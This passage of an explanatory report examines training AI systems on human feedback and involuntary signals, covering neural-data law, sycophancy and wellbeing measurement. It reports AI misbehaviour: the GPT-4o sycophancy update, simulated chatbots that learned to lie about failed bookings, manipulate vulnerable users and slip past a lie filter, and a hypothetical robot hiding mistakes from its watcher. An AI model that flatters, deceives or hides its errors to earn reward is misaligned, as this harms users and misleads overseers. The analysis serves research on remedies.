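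The ban has applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum found in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that no authority announced any action under the ban in its first year. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponing the duties on high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition outside work and education.

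In the United States, Colorado, California, Montana, Connecticut and Vermont have passed laws on neural data. Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill, but it was still unsigned when Pluribus News published *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. Connecticut generally forbids companies to process neural data unless doing so is reasonably necessary or the person expressly consents, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). Montana requires express consent to collect the data and for several later uses, including marketing and research.

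State neural data laws cover fewer signals than the phrase "mental privacy" suggests. The law firm Cooley, in *Wave of State Legislation Targets Mental Privacy and Neural Data* (2025), uses the phrase for the protection of data from brain activity, together with inferences about emotions and preferences. But Montana's law excludes information from the physical effects of neural activity, such as a widening pupil. Connecticut's law covers only data from the central nervous system, and other states use different definitions, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem*. A law can therefore protect a brain recording but not a pupil recording, even when a company uses both to estimate the same thing.

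In Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025), the medical director of the Neurorights Foundation says the laws in Colorado, California and Montana protect the data but don't regulate the AI that uses it. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, worries about what companies will be able to learn in five years from recordings they make today. Someone who agrees to share a brain recording now can't know everything it will later reveal.

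UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It urges governments to protect mental privacy and prevent misuse in commerce and employment, according to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*. It also warns of products that influence behaviour or encourage dependency, which would include a headset that used brain data to keep someone watching. But it isn't legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, so it stops a use only where a country writes it into law.

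The table shows how the EU and state laws apply to four ways of collecting training data. Other privacy laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, may add restrictions.

| Use | EU AI Act | US state laws on neural data |
|---|---|---|
| A data company infers raters' satisfaction from their faces at work | Banned | Generally not covered |
| A video app infers viewers' amusement through a phone camera at home | Allowed if the app tells them | Generally not covered |
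| A chatbot company predicts preferred answers from mouse movements | Probably outside the ban, unless it infers emotions at work or in education | Not covered |
| A headset maker trains on customers' satisfaction, decoded from brain activity | Allowed outside work and education if it tells them | Needs express consent in Montana, and usually in Connecticut |

Companies could dispute the first row. A data company might, like Cui and colleagues, relate raters' facial movements directly to a reward without labelling any emotion, and then argue that it had inferred none. A regulator could reply that a score for how much a rater likes an answer measures satisfaction, which Recital 18 lists as an emotion.

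## What happens when a system is optimised against these signals

Signals can go wrong in two ways. In misreporting, the person gives a false signal, like a viewer who calls a documentary time well spent in order to sound cultured. In influence, the system changes the signal without improving the person's welfare, like a chatbot that gets a thumbs-up by flattering the user. The flattered user may be sincere, so honest answers don't prevent influence.

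Developers can often correct for misreporting if it follows a regular pattern, as Bernheim and colleagues did when they discounted what people said they would buy. Influence is harder to correct because training makes it worse. Suppose someone has fallen out with a friend and asks a chatbot about it. Reply A helps them see what went wrong, which improves their situation by 2 points and raises their rating of the chatbot by 1. Reply B tells them they were right, which doesn't improve their situation but raises the rating by 3. A preference learner that maximises ratings will pick B.

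More data only makes the learner more likely to rank B above A. If individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, a learner with four ratings of each reply will rank B higher about 76% of the time and pick A by luck the rest of the time. With 100 ratings of each, it will rank B higher more than 99.9% of the time.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as an output's true value minus its measured reward. In the example, the gap is 1 for reply A and −3 for reply B. The paper also describes another source of error, which more ratings can reduce. Strong training pushes a system towards unusual outputs that the reward model has seldom seen and therefore scores unreliably. The scores in the example are accurate, however, because people do rate B higher.

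### Faking a signal and provoking one

The table gives examples of both problems for each kind of signal.

| Signal | How a person can misreport | How a system can influence the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, watch time and purchases | Leaving a video running, or clicking to steer the feed | Starting the next clip automatically, or misdescribing a product |
| Hypothetical choices | Naming the virtuous option | Describing one option more warmly |
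| Ratings and comparisons | Answering carelessly or strategically | Flattering the person, or hiding a failure |
| Satisfaction and mood reports | Giving the expected answer | Persuading the person that a bad outcome was a good one |
| Bodily reactions | Exaggerating a smile (a pulse is harder to control) | Adding jokes, suspense or soothing music |
| Brain activity | Little, apart from not paying attention | Avoiding surprises, or making mistakes out of sight |

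Some people give chatbots misleading data. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Some users had pitched deliberately weak business ideas to ChatGPT, or posed as someone else, to test whether it would agree with anything. A learner that took those conversations at face value would misjudge what the users wanted.

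Involuntary signals are harder to fake in this way, but a system can provoke them just as easily. Suppose a robot's reward is 1 − p(ErrP), where an ErrP is an error-related potential, and the robot makes mistakes in 10% of its moves while a person watches. It can halve the number of ErrPs by halving its mistakes, or by making half of them behind a box where the person can't see. Both earn the same reward. The robot can also earn more by moving slowly along the same path every time, because people react less to movements they expect.

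The ErrP experiments described earlier were poorly suited to detecting this because neither system could affect a live watcher as it learned. Kim and colleagues trained their robot arm on old recordings, and in the main version of Xu and colleagues' experiment, people finished watching before the program began to learn.

Clicks and purchases can be manipulated too. A platform can lengthen sessions with content that people find hard to stop watching, and a shopper who believes a false description buys the wrong television. The signals differ more in whether the person finds out in time to correct them. The shopper learns the truth when the television arrives and can return it, which is a new choice that corrects the record. An ErrP is over within half a second and a thumbs-up is given within a minute, usually before the person has discovered a problem.

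### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning unwarranted agreement or praise.

The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

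Before release, OpenAI's automated test results for the model generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' positive reactions, and later described this as "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

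This account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data, because the same update changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. The failure of the user trial is easier to explain, because the company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up data and so was using the signal to check for the signal's own effects.

### Chatbots that learned whom to manipulate

Five months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced far more harmful behaviour in simulations, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies. They trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

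In one setting, the chatbot tried to book travel, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim the booking had gone through. In another, users discussed problems such as drug use with a therapist chatbot. Williams and colleagues made some of these users "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits and to behave properly with everyone else.

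Targeting gameable users raises the chatbot's score because it can tell them apart from other users. If it gains one point from each of 20 gameable users and loses none with the other 980, its total rises by 20 points. The background descriptions in the main experiment implied that the gameable users were gullible or overdependent, but the results also held without that hint.

Attempts to prevent the harm worked only partly. Even when safety examples made up to 75% of the training data, the chatbot still learned much of the harmful behaviour, although it scored better on standard safety tests. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying, but it then learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

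The study shows what a learner can do with bad feedback, but not how often real people give it. Language models played the users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. The chatbots were small by today's standards, though larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested real people, but first compared 11 leading models with human advisers. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the advisers did. The researchers also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, selecting posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

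Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effects. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed one of their own past conflicts with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done and the other disapproved. The table shows the effect of the endorsing version on seven-point scales.

| What participants reported | Effect of the endorsing chatbot |
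|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the chatbot's replies | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 |

Participants rated the endorsing version more highly but were less willing to repair the relationship after using it. A learner trained on these ratings would therefore favour the endorsing version, and one trained to maximise return visits probably would too. The effect seems to go beyond answers on a scale. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

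The live experiment doesn't show that endorsement made anyone's life worse. Some participants may have been in the right, and repairing a relationship can benefit the other person more than the user. The other two experiments avoid part of this problem by using imagined conflicts in which the Reddit community had already blamed the person, and the effects there were larger. But all three compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, and "dependence" here means that participants said after a single exchange that they intended to return. Some people also want affirmation for good reasons. Noshin and colleagues found that users dealing with trauma or isolation often sought it as emotional support.

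How much people favour agreeable replies varies by context. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the replies were in three public datasets of human comparisons. For each dataset, they took the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one.

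| Dataset | Who compared the replies | All claims by users | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public with their own questions | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user's claim was valid. The preference for unwarranted agreement was strong in one dataset and slightly reversed in another, so developers can reduce the problem by choosing carefully whom to ask and how. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model trained on many valid claims might learn that agreement in general earns reward.

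Better training data also won't fix everything, because what a model knows about its user affects its replies after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Personal information can therefore make a model more agreeable without further training, although this isn't the deliberate-looking targeting seen in the 2024 simulations.

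### Asking later and combining signals

A developer could wait a month before asking the person who fell out with a friend for a verdict. If that verdict matched their situation, reply A would score 2 and reply B would score 0. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment supports this approach, since the chatbot trained on hindsight led people to better purchases. But those shoppers learned whether the product met their requirement. Waiting doesn't help if B's effect on the person's opinion lasts, because someone convinced by a chatbot that they were right may lose the friend without ever apologising and still blame the friend a month later.

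Asking later also means waiting longer for fewer answers. Anderson and colleagues, who propose an optional chatbot mode for long-term wellbeing, accept that feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the delay grows. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI blamed a focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The result depends on how a company measures that satisfaction. Return visits would be a poor measure, because participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more eager to return to the chatbot that endorsed them.

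Another remedy is to combine signals that fail in different ways. Suppose the developer adds the later verdict to the immediate rating:

score = rating + w × later verdict

Reply A scores 1 + 2w and reply B scores 3, where w is the weight on the later verdict, so A scores higher if w is greater than 1. If the second signal is instead the wish to use the chatbot again, and A raises this by 1 and B by 2, B scores higher at every positive weight because both signals then reward flattery.

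The GPT-4o update shows how hard it is to weight different reward signals. OpenAI was already combining several, and it said the new mixture weakened one that had been working. A model can also learn to get around a filter. When a filter blocked lying by Williams and colleagues' booking assistant, the assistant learned to give a reply that passed the filter and still satisfied the user.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta gave different signals unequal roles in training a chatbot for social conversation. Trained annotators' comparisons supplied the main reward. The researchers found users' reactions noisy, and eventually used predictions of a thumbs-up or a continued conversation only to select examples for the model to imitate. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, which suggests that the arrangement was workable. But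 because engagement was also the goal, the increases give little evidence about whether users were better off.

### Limiting how far training goes

Developers can also avoid over-optimising the signal, usually by increasing β, the weight on the penalty for differing from the original model. With this penalty, the optimal model gives each reply a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(reward/β).

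Suppose the chatbot can also give a vague reply, C, that changes neither the person's situation nor the rating. The original chatbot gives C 70% of the time, A 29% and B 1%.

| β | Reply C | Reply A | Reply B | Average rating gain | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 41% | 47% | 12% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 31% | 59% | 2.07 | 0.62 |
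| 0.25 | Under 0.1% | 1% | 99% | 2.98 | 0.02 |

Light training on ratings helps, mostly by replacing vague replies with useful ones, but heavier training replaces the useful replies with flattery. The average rating rises throughout, so the developer can't tell from ratings alone when to stop. If the chatbot had chosen only between useful and flattering replies before training, any training on ratings would have made its replies worse.

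Meta ran into a form of this problem with the twelfth version of its social chatbot. A reward model based on user traffic rated the new version's replies higher 70.7% of the time, while one based on internal traffic rated them higher only 43.7% of the time. When the company tested the new version on users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had gone beyond the range in which the reward model was reliable. They set a ceiling of 65% on such win rates, with 60% as the ideal, and engagement recovered in the next three versions. The ceiling may not fully explain the recovery, because the team also changed its data and annotation guidelines to curb a surge in emojis. A ceiling like this can catch a reward model's errors, but not flattery that users really do reward.

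### Limiting changes to the person

A different approach restricts what the system may do to people's preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, compare how someone's preferences would develop with the system and under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. At each time t,

gap(t) = distance between average preferences with the system and under the baseline

One approach measures the gap, at each point in time, between a user's preference under a recommender and what it would have been without it, then limits both the sum of the gaps and the size of each one. Suppose a viewer's taste for short clips over long films would stay at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 without the recommender, but would rise to 0.52, 0.56 and 0.62 over three months with it. The gaps are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12, which add up to 0.20. A total limit of 0.15 would rule this recommender out, and so would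 a limit of 0.10 on any single gap.

This rule wouldn't stop the booking assistant from lying, because a false confirmation changes what travellers believe rather than what they want. Kanwal and Tran therefore also require that errors in the factual beliefs behind people's preferences not grow on average. They also want people to endorse the result, judged by the preferences they end up with. On its own, that test would reward a system for turning people into its admirers, so it must be combined with the limits on influence.

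To apply these limits, a developer would have to estimate preferences from behaviour and answers, and the system can influence both. The baseline is also hard to choose. The rule would penalise a recommender for teaching someone to love opera, and Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention doesn't suit cases such as addiction, where a change may be what the person needs. A stricter rule would allow only policies that are at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might have. They expect that this would often recommend doing nothing. Their proposal is a formal sketch, and they report no experiments.

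### Keeping a signal out of training

A developer could instead train on ratings and use the later verdict only as a check. Training favours replies that raise whatever it rewards, whether or not they help the person. If the verdict isn't rewarded, nothing directly pushes the chatbot towards replies that improve the verdict without helping. In the table with three replies, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 raises the average rating gain from 0.82 to 2.98, but the average improvement falls from 0.93 to 0.02. A later verdict that tracked people's situations would reveal that fall.

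Using the verdict to check the chatbot also takes far less data than training on it. If verdicts have a standard deviation of 4 points, the rule of thumb for sample sizes given earlier implies that about 310 people for each version are needed to detect that fall. Training on the verdict would rely mostly on a model that predicts verdicts, and the chatbot could exploit that model's mistakes. If the verdict is used only as a check, however, the chatbot learns nothing from it directly.

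A check on a trained system has to use information that the training signal misses. A traveller who believes a chatbot's false booking confirmation gives a thumbs-up, looks pleased and shows no ErrP (the brain's response to a perceived error). If the chatbot was trained on one of these reactions, checking the others wouldn't reveal the false confirmation. An involuntary signal isn't a better check merely because people can't fake it. The airline's records could reveal the error, and so could asking the traveller after the day of the flight.

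Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Williams and colleagues found that public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect their manipulative chatbots. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots' test scores matched those of the original model. Suppose a new version lowers the verdicts of 2% of people by 2 points each and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The average falls by 0.04, and by the same rule of thumb a company would need about 160,000 verdicts per version to detect the change. Reading conversations with people who seem unusually dependent on the chatbot would probably reveal more than a larger survey.

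Somebody must also have the power to act on a bad result. The expert testers at OpenAI were a check outside training, and they noticed something wrong, but the company gave more weight to the users who liked the model. It has since committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. It will sometimes hold back a version because a few testers dislike its tone, and some of those versions would have been harmless.

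## Whether the signals measure welfare

Even if an app asks a viewer about last night and doesn't train on the answer, it may learn little about how the viewer's life is going. The viewer might have answered differently an hour later, or might mean something different by 4 out of 10 than most people do. A rating that is precise and comparable between people could still leave out things that matter to the viewer. Most research on these problems concerns questions about happiness and life satisfaction.

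### How steady the answers are

Krueger and Schkade (2007), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, asked 229 employed women in Texas the same questions on two Thursdays two weeks apart. Their two answers about overall life satisfaction correlated at 0.59. The correlation was 0.64 for net affect, which is a person's good feelings minus their bad ones over the previous day, weighted by how long each episode lasted. For household income, it was 0.96.

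To interpret such figures, researchers treat each answer as a true value plus an error and define

reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If the true values stay the same and the errors on the two occasions are independent, the correlation between the answers equals this ratio. On those assumptions, 59% of the variation in the women's reported life satisfaction reflected real differences and 41% was noise. Someone who always answers cheerfully makes the same error twice, which makes the measure look more reliable than it is. Real changes over the two weeks make it look less reliable than it is.

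This kind of noise makes correlations look weaker than they are. If late-night viewing had a true correlation of −0.5 with life satisfaction, and the app measured viewing perfectly, a life-satisfaction survey with a reliability of 0.59 would show a correlation of about −0.38 (−0.5 times the square root of 0.59).

*Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) reports a correlation of only 0.62 between people's answers about their well-being at the start and end of an hour-long interview, though lives change little in an hour. Estimates from surveys that followed people for years are a little higher, at 0.67 to 0.75. Asking more questions improves reliability because the errors in individual answers partly cancel. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* gives a reliability of about 0.67 for single questions and 0.80 for a five-question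 scale.

Ratings of momentary mood are harder to test for consistency, because mood itself changes. Vanhasbroeck (2024) addressed this with a game that showed 1,398 people the same sequence of wins and losses several times without telling them that it repeated. Their ratings of how they felt were moderately to highly consistent, and the type of rating scale made no difference.

A developer shouldn't choose a question only because its ratings are the most reliable. Krueger and Schkade found that feeling depressed varied mostly from person to person, while feeling tense depended more on what someone was doing. Feelings that varied more from person to person tended to have more reliable ratings. A very steady measure may therefore mostly reflect temperament, which an app is unlikely to change in a week.

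### What a larger sample can't fix

Suppose the app collects 10,000 morning ratings from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of the average is

2 / √10,000 = 0.02

If the true average is 6 but people raise their answers by half a point to seem content, the app will report about 6.5, give or take 0.04. A million ratings would shrink that margin to 0.004 but would not reduce the half-point bias.

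The bias does less harm when the company compares two versions of the app. If it shifts users' answers by the same half point in both versions, it doesn't affect the difference between their ratings. But if only one version shows a joke just before the question, and the joke raises the ratings, the difference will include the joke's effect.

For a long time, psychologists thought that passing moods and the order of questions had large effects on how satisfied people said they were with their lives. In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore asked people about their lives after having them write about happy or unhappy events, or on days with better or worse weather. People in a better mood reported much higher life satisfaction, unless the researchers had drawn attention to the cause of the mood. In 1988, Schwarz and two other researchers found that people's satisfaction with dating was much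 more closely related to their satisfaction with life when they were asked about dating first.

Most of these effects shrank when researchers tested them on more people. According to Lucas, the early mood studies averaged 11 people per condition and typically reported effects of 1 to 2.5 standard deviations. Those effects are at least as large as the ones such procedures have on mood itself, which is implausible if the procedures change life satisfaction only by changing mood. Nine replications, with five to ten times as many people, put the effect at around 0.15 standard deviations. Lucas and a colleague found no effect of the weather among almost a million Americans. Larger studies of question order found only small differences.

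The economist Angus Deaton did find a sizeable effect in a large Gallup survey. People reported moderately lower life satisfaction if the interviewer had just asked them about politics, but asking a question about their own lives in between removed the effect. An app that asks for a rating straight after a clip about an election could have the same problem, and the same simple remedy. But these studies asked about life as a whole, on which people may have fairly settled views, and their ratings of a single evening could be easier to sway.

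Lucas concludes that self-reports measure people's evaluations of their lives quite well. Part of his evidence is that self-reports correlate at 0.42 with reports from people who know the respondent. That is far from perfect agreement, but friends and relatives couldn't have known the respondent's mood during the survey, so that mood doesn't explain the correlation.

### Whether one person's 7 is another's

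A recommender that learns from one viewer's ratings can compare that viewer's evenings with each other, even if the viewer rates harshly, as long as the viewer is equally harsh every day. A company that picks one version of the app for everybody has to weigh some people's gains against other people's losses, and averaging the ratings does this even if nobody intended it.

Suppose a new version raises Ana's rating from 5 to 6 and lowers Ben's from 8 to 6. The average falls from 6.5 to 6, so the company drops the new version. But if Ana only uses 4 to 6 for the same range of feelings that Ben rates from 0 to 10, one of her points is worth five of his, and she gained more than he lost. Assigning people to versions at random puts similar numbers of harsh and generous raters in each group, so those differences cancel out, but people who use more of the scale still count for more.

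Cloos, Siepe and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Consistency of Visual Analog Scales in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, measured how differently people use a rating scale. They recruited 3,761 Norwegian adults to rate their feelings on a phone up to four times a day for 30 days, and 2,718 completed the final survey. On a happiness slider from 0 to 100, 82% placed "neutral" within five points of the middle, and 89% did so on a slider from "very bad" to "very good". Among the rest, people who had given higher ratings during the month tended to place neutral higher. Someone who steadily reports 70 may therefore be cheerful or may just feel the same as ever.

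Before and after the month, the participants also rated how happy or sad certain events would make them, such as losing a wallet or spending time with good friends. The median change was between 0 and 5 points out of 100, so answering the same questions repeatedly didn't shift people's scales much. This is encouraging for comparing one person's ratings with each other. Agreement on the middle of the scale helps with comparisons between people, but it doesn't show that they agree on the ends.

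A developer could use such events to translate one person's scale into another's. Say Ana rates losing a wallet at 40 and an evening with friends at 70, while Ben rates them at 20 and 80. If both events feel the same to both people, Ana's 50 corresponds on Ben's scale to

20 + 60 × (50 − 40) / 30 = 40

The weak point is the assumption that the events feel the same to everyone. Losing a wallet is worse for someone with no savings, and the adjustment would wrongly attribute that difference to how the person uses the scale.

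Another approach is to use a measure that doesn't require people to use the rating scale in the same way. Krueger and Schkade calculated the share of the day when each woman's strongest feeling was negative. This only requires comparing her own feelings with each other, so doubling all her ratings would leave the share unchanged. But the measure is cruder. It counts mild irritation the same as despair, and its correlation between the two Thursdays was 0.50.

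### Bond and Lang's objection

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, raise a problem that would remain even if everyone used the scale in the same way. Happiness surveys often offer answers such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". The answers have an order, but researchers don't know the distances between them. For example, the users of two versions of an app might answer as follows.

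| Answer | Usual score | Another score in the same order | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 1 | 0 | 10% | 40% |
| Pretty happy | 2 | 2 | 80% | 10% |
| Very happy | 3 | 3 | 10% | 50% |
| Average with the usual scores | | | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Average with the other scores | | | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Version B wins with the usual scores but loses if the bottom answer belongs further from the middle. The answers alone don't establish which scores are right.

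This reversal is possible because version B has more users at both extremes. If version B had produced 10%, 60% and 30%, it would have moved people only upwards, and no scoring that kept the answers in order could make it lose. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) show in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* that relabelling can reverse a result only if the thing under study affects people differently at different levels of happiness, and they provide a simple test for whether a reversal is possible. A company could run such a test on its own survey data before trusting an average.

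Bond and Lang's objection goes deeper, because each answer covers a range of feelings. Two people who both say "very happy" needn't be equally happy, so even an apparently clear ranking depends on how happiness is spread within each answer. Economists commonly deal with this by assuming that happiness h follows a bell curve in each group, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. But if h ranks people correctly, so does e^h, which stretches the top of the scale. Its average is

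average of e^h = exp(μ + σ²/2)

If version A has a mean h of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and version B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5, version A has the higher average h. But the average of e^h is exp(1.5), or about 4.5, for A and exp(1.925), or about 6.9, for B. The transformation keeps individuals in the same order but reverses the ranking of the two averages. The ranking of the averages is safe from this kind of transformation only if the standard deviations are exactly equal. Bond and Lang tested the conditions for ranking groups without assuming a particular curve in nine prominent areas of happiness research, and rejected them.

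### How much stretching is plausible?

On the scale e^h, each step up is worth 2.7 times the step below it. One reply to Bond and Lang is that people don't use scales in such a strange way. *The comparability of subjective scales* argues that we have good reason to reject the assumptions behind their reversals. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close a scale's steps are to equal, rather than whether they are exactly equal.

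It is more useful for a developer to ask how unequal the steps must be to reverse a ranking, because that question has a numerical answer in each case. In the example with the two bell curves, version B overtakes version A once each step is worth about 38% more than the one below. Someone who thinks the steps differ by 10% can keep the original ranking. If the two means were closer, a smaller difference between steps would reverse it.

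Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether people's satisfaction ratings predict what they go on to do. They used about 700,000 observations from long-running surveys in Germany, Britain and Australia. People had rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health, and the researchers checked who had moved, separated, changed jobs or gone to hospital a year later. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the single rating predicted these events better than a set of economic and social facts that included income, education and marital status. The margins were often thin. For moving house in Britain, the rating explained 17.7% of the variation and the economic and social facts explained 17.3%.

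The shape of the relationship matters more for Bond and Lang's objection. As a person's satisfaction fell, their chance of leaving rose by roughly similar amounts for each point lost. Kaiser and Oswald infer that people somehow choose their numbers as though they had a reliable scale for their feelings.

Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues reject this inference in *Discourse on measurement* (2025), arguing that a number can predict well without measuring anything. They imagine a survey that asks people how many Beach Boys records they have bought. The answers would correlate with age and therefore predict arthritis, but they wouldn't measure anyone's health.

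The Beach Boys example is a little unfair to Kaiser and Oswald, who compared each person with themselves in other years and adjusted for age, so a general difference between older and younger people can't produce their result. But the objection still applies to the claim that the points on the scale are equal steps of feeling. The nearly straight line shows this only if the chance of leaving also rises evenly with unhappiness. If people put up with a bad job until it becomes unbearable and then quit, a straight line would mean that the points are unequal. Researchers can't tell which pattern holds without a separate measure of the feeling.

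A developer who uses ratings only as a predictor can ignore this dispute, since a forecast needs only a stable relationship between the ratings and what they predict. The dispute matters when ratings are a target or a check, and it can matter even for one viewer. The order of two ratings is enough to show that Tuesday was better than Monday, but comparing three evenings rated 7, 7 and 7 with three rated 9, 9 and 2 requires the distances between ratings. The first set has the higher average, 7 against 6.7. If the bad evening should have been rated 5 instead of 2, the order would stay the same, but the second set would average 7.7. Counting how many evenings were better than the viewer's median avoids this problem, but then a miserable evening counts the same as a slightly dull one.

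### Do people choose what they expect to make them happy?

Even precise ratings on a perfect scale might miss part of what people care about. In a 2012 study, the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones gave people pairs of hypothetical options and asked which they would choose and which would make them happier. The two answers usually matched. The exceptions were systematic, with people giving weight to a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status as well as their own happiness.

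In 2014, Benjamin and three other economists published a study of real choices that young doctors had made when ranking hospital training posts. Kaiser and Oswald note that the rankings correlated with how happy the doctors expected to be. That doesn't mean the doctors wanted only happiness. According to Bernheim and colleagues, a central finding of Benjamin's research from that year is that people don't try to maximise their own happiness or satisfaction when they choose.

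In the exceptions, people may knowingly give up some happiness for something they value more, such as a job that supports their parents. In that case, a system that maximised their happiness ratings would work against them. Or they may be making a mistake, such as taking a prestigious job they later regret. The pattern of choices fits both explanations. But people in these studies chose options they predicted would make them less happy, so the choices can't all be mistakes about what would make them happy. Anyone who calls them mistakes has to argue that people should care more about happiness than they do.

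### The Aggregation Problem

A question about happiness also asks people to combine many feelings into one number. Bernheim and colleagues call the difficulty this creates the Aggregation Problem, and illustrate it with a man called Norman. His hunger stands at 3 and his fatigue at 6, where higher numbers mean that he feels better, and nothing else affects how he feels. Asked how happy he is, Norman says 4. Asked how satisfied he is, he says 5. Both answers are honest:

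happiness = ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 6 = 4

satisfaction = ⅓ × 3 + ⅔ × 6 = 5

Norman associates "happy" more with being well fed and "satisfied" more with having energy, so he weights hunger and fatigue differently for each word. After a second evening, his hunger is 6 and his fatigue is 3, and he rates his happiness at 5 and his satisfaction at 4. A system that maximised his happiness would choose the second evening, while one that maximised his satisfaction would choose the first. The company's choice of word would therefore determine which evening the system chose, probably without the company noticing.

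Bernheim and colleagues find it implausible that Norman reads off a general feeling of wellbeing without combining anything, as a defender of surveys might claim. One reason is that small changes of wording change people's answers. They add that even if he did, he would be giving that one feeling all the weight, and someone would still have to show that it captures his whole welfare and that the question led him to the right feeling. They propose taking the weights from people's choices, but this brings back the problem of the viewer who keeps swiping despite knowing how tired they will be tomorrow.

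The better defence is that a rough measure can still be more accurate than watch time. Suppose a long evening of videos scores 7 for amusement and 2 for rest, and a short one scores 6 and 7. If the correct weights are equal, the short evening is better, by 6.5 to 4.5. If a survey question led the viewer to weigh amusement twice as heavily as rest, the short evening would still score higher, by 6.3 to 5.3. The order would be wrong only if the question led the viewer to weigh amusement more than five times as heavily as rest. Watch time ranks the long evening higher whatever the weights are.

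This defence works when one option is clearly better, as in the example, or when all of a person's feelings favour the same option. It is much weaker for the small differences that companies usually test. If the short evening had scored 6 for amusement and 3.5 for rest, doubling the weight on amusement would have turned its lead of 0.25 into a deficit of about 0.17, and the survey would have picked the wrong evening.

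### What each theory of welfare makes of the evidence

Whether there are correct weights for Norman's feelings depends on what welfare is. Some philosophers think it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, and others think it consists of getting what one wants. A third view is that certain things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The app's information about its late-night viewer is relevant in a different way under each view.

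| If welfare consists of | Watching until midnight | Mood ratings | The morning complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
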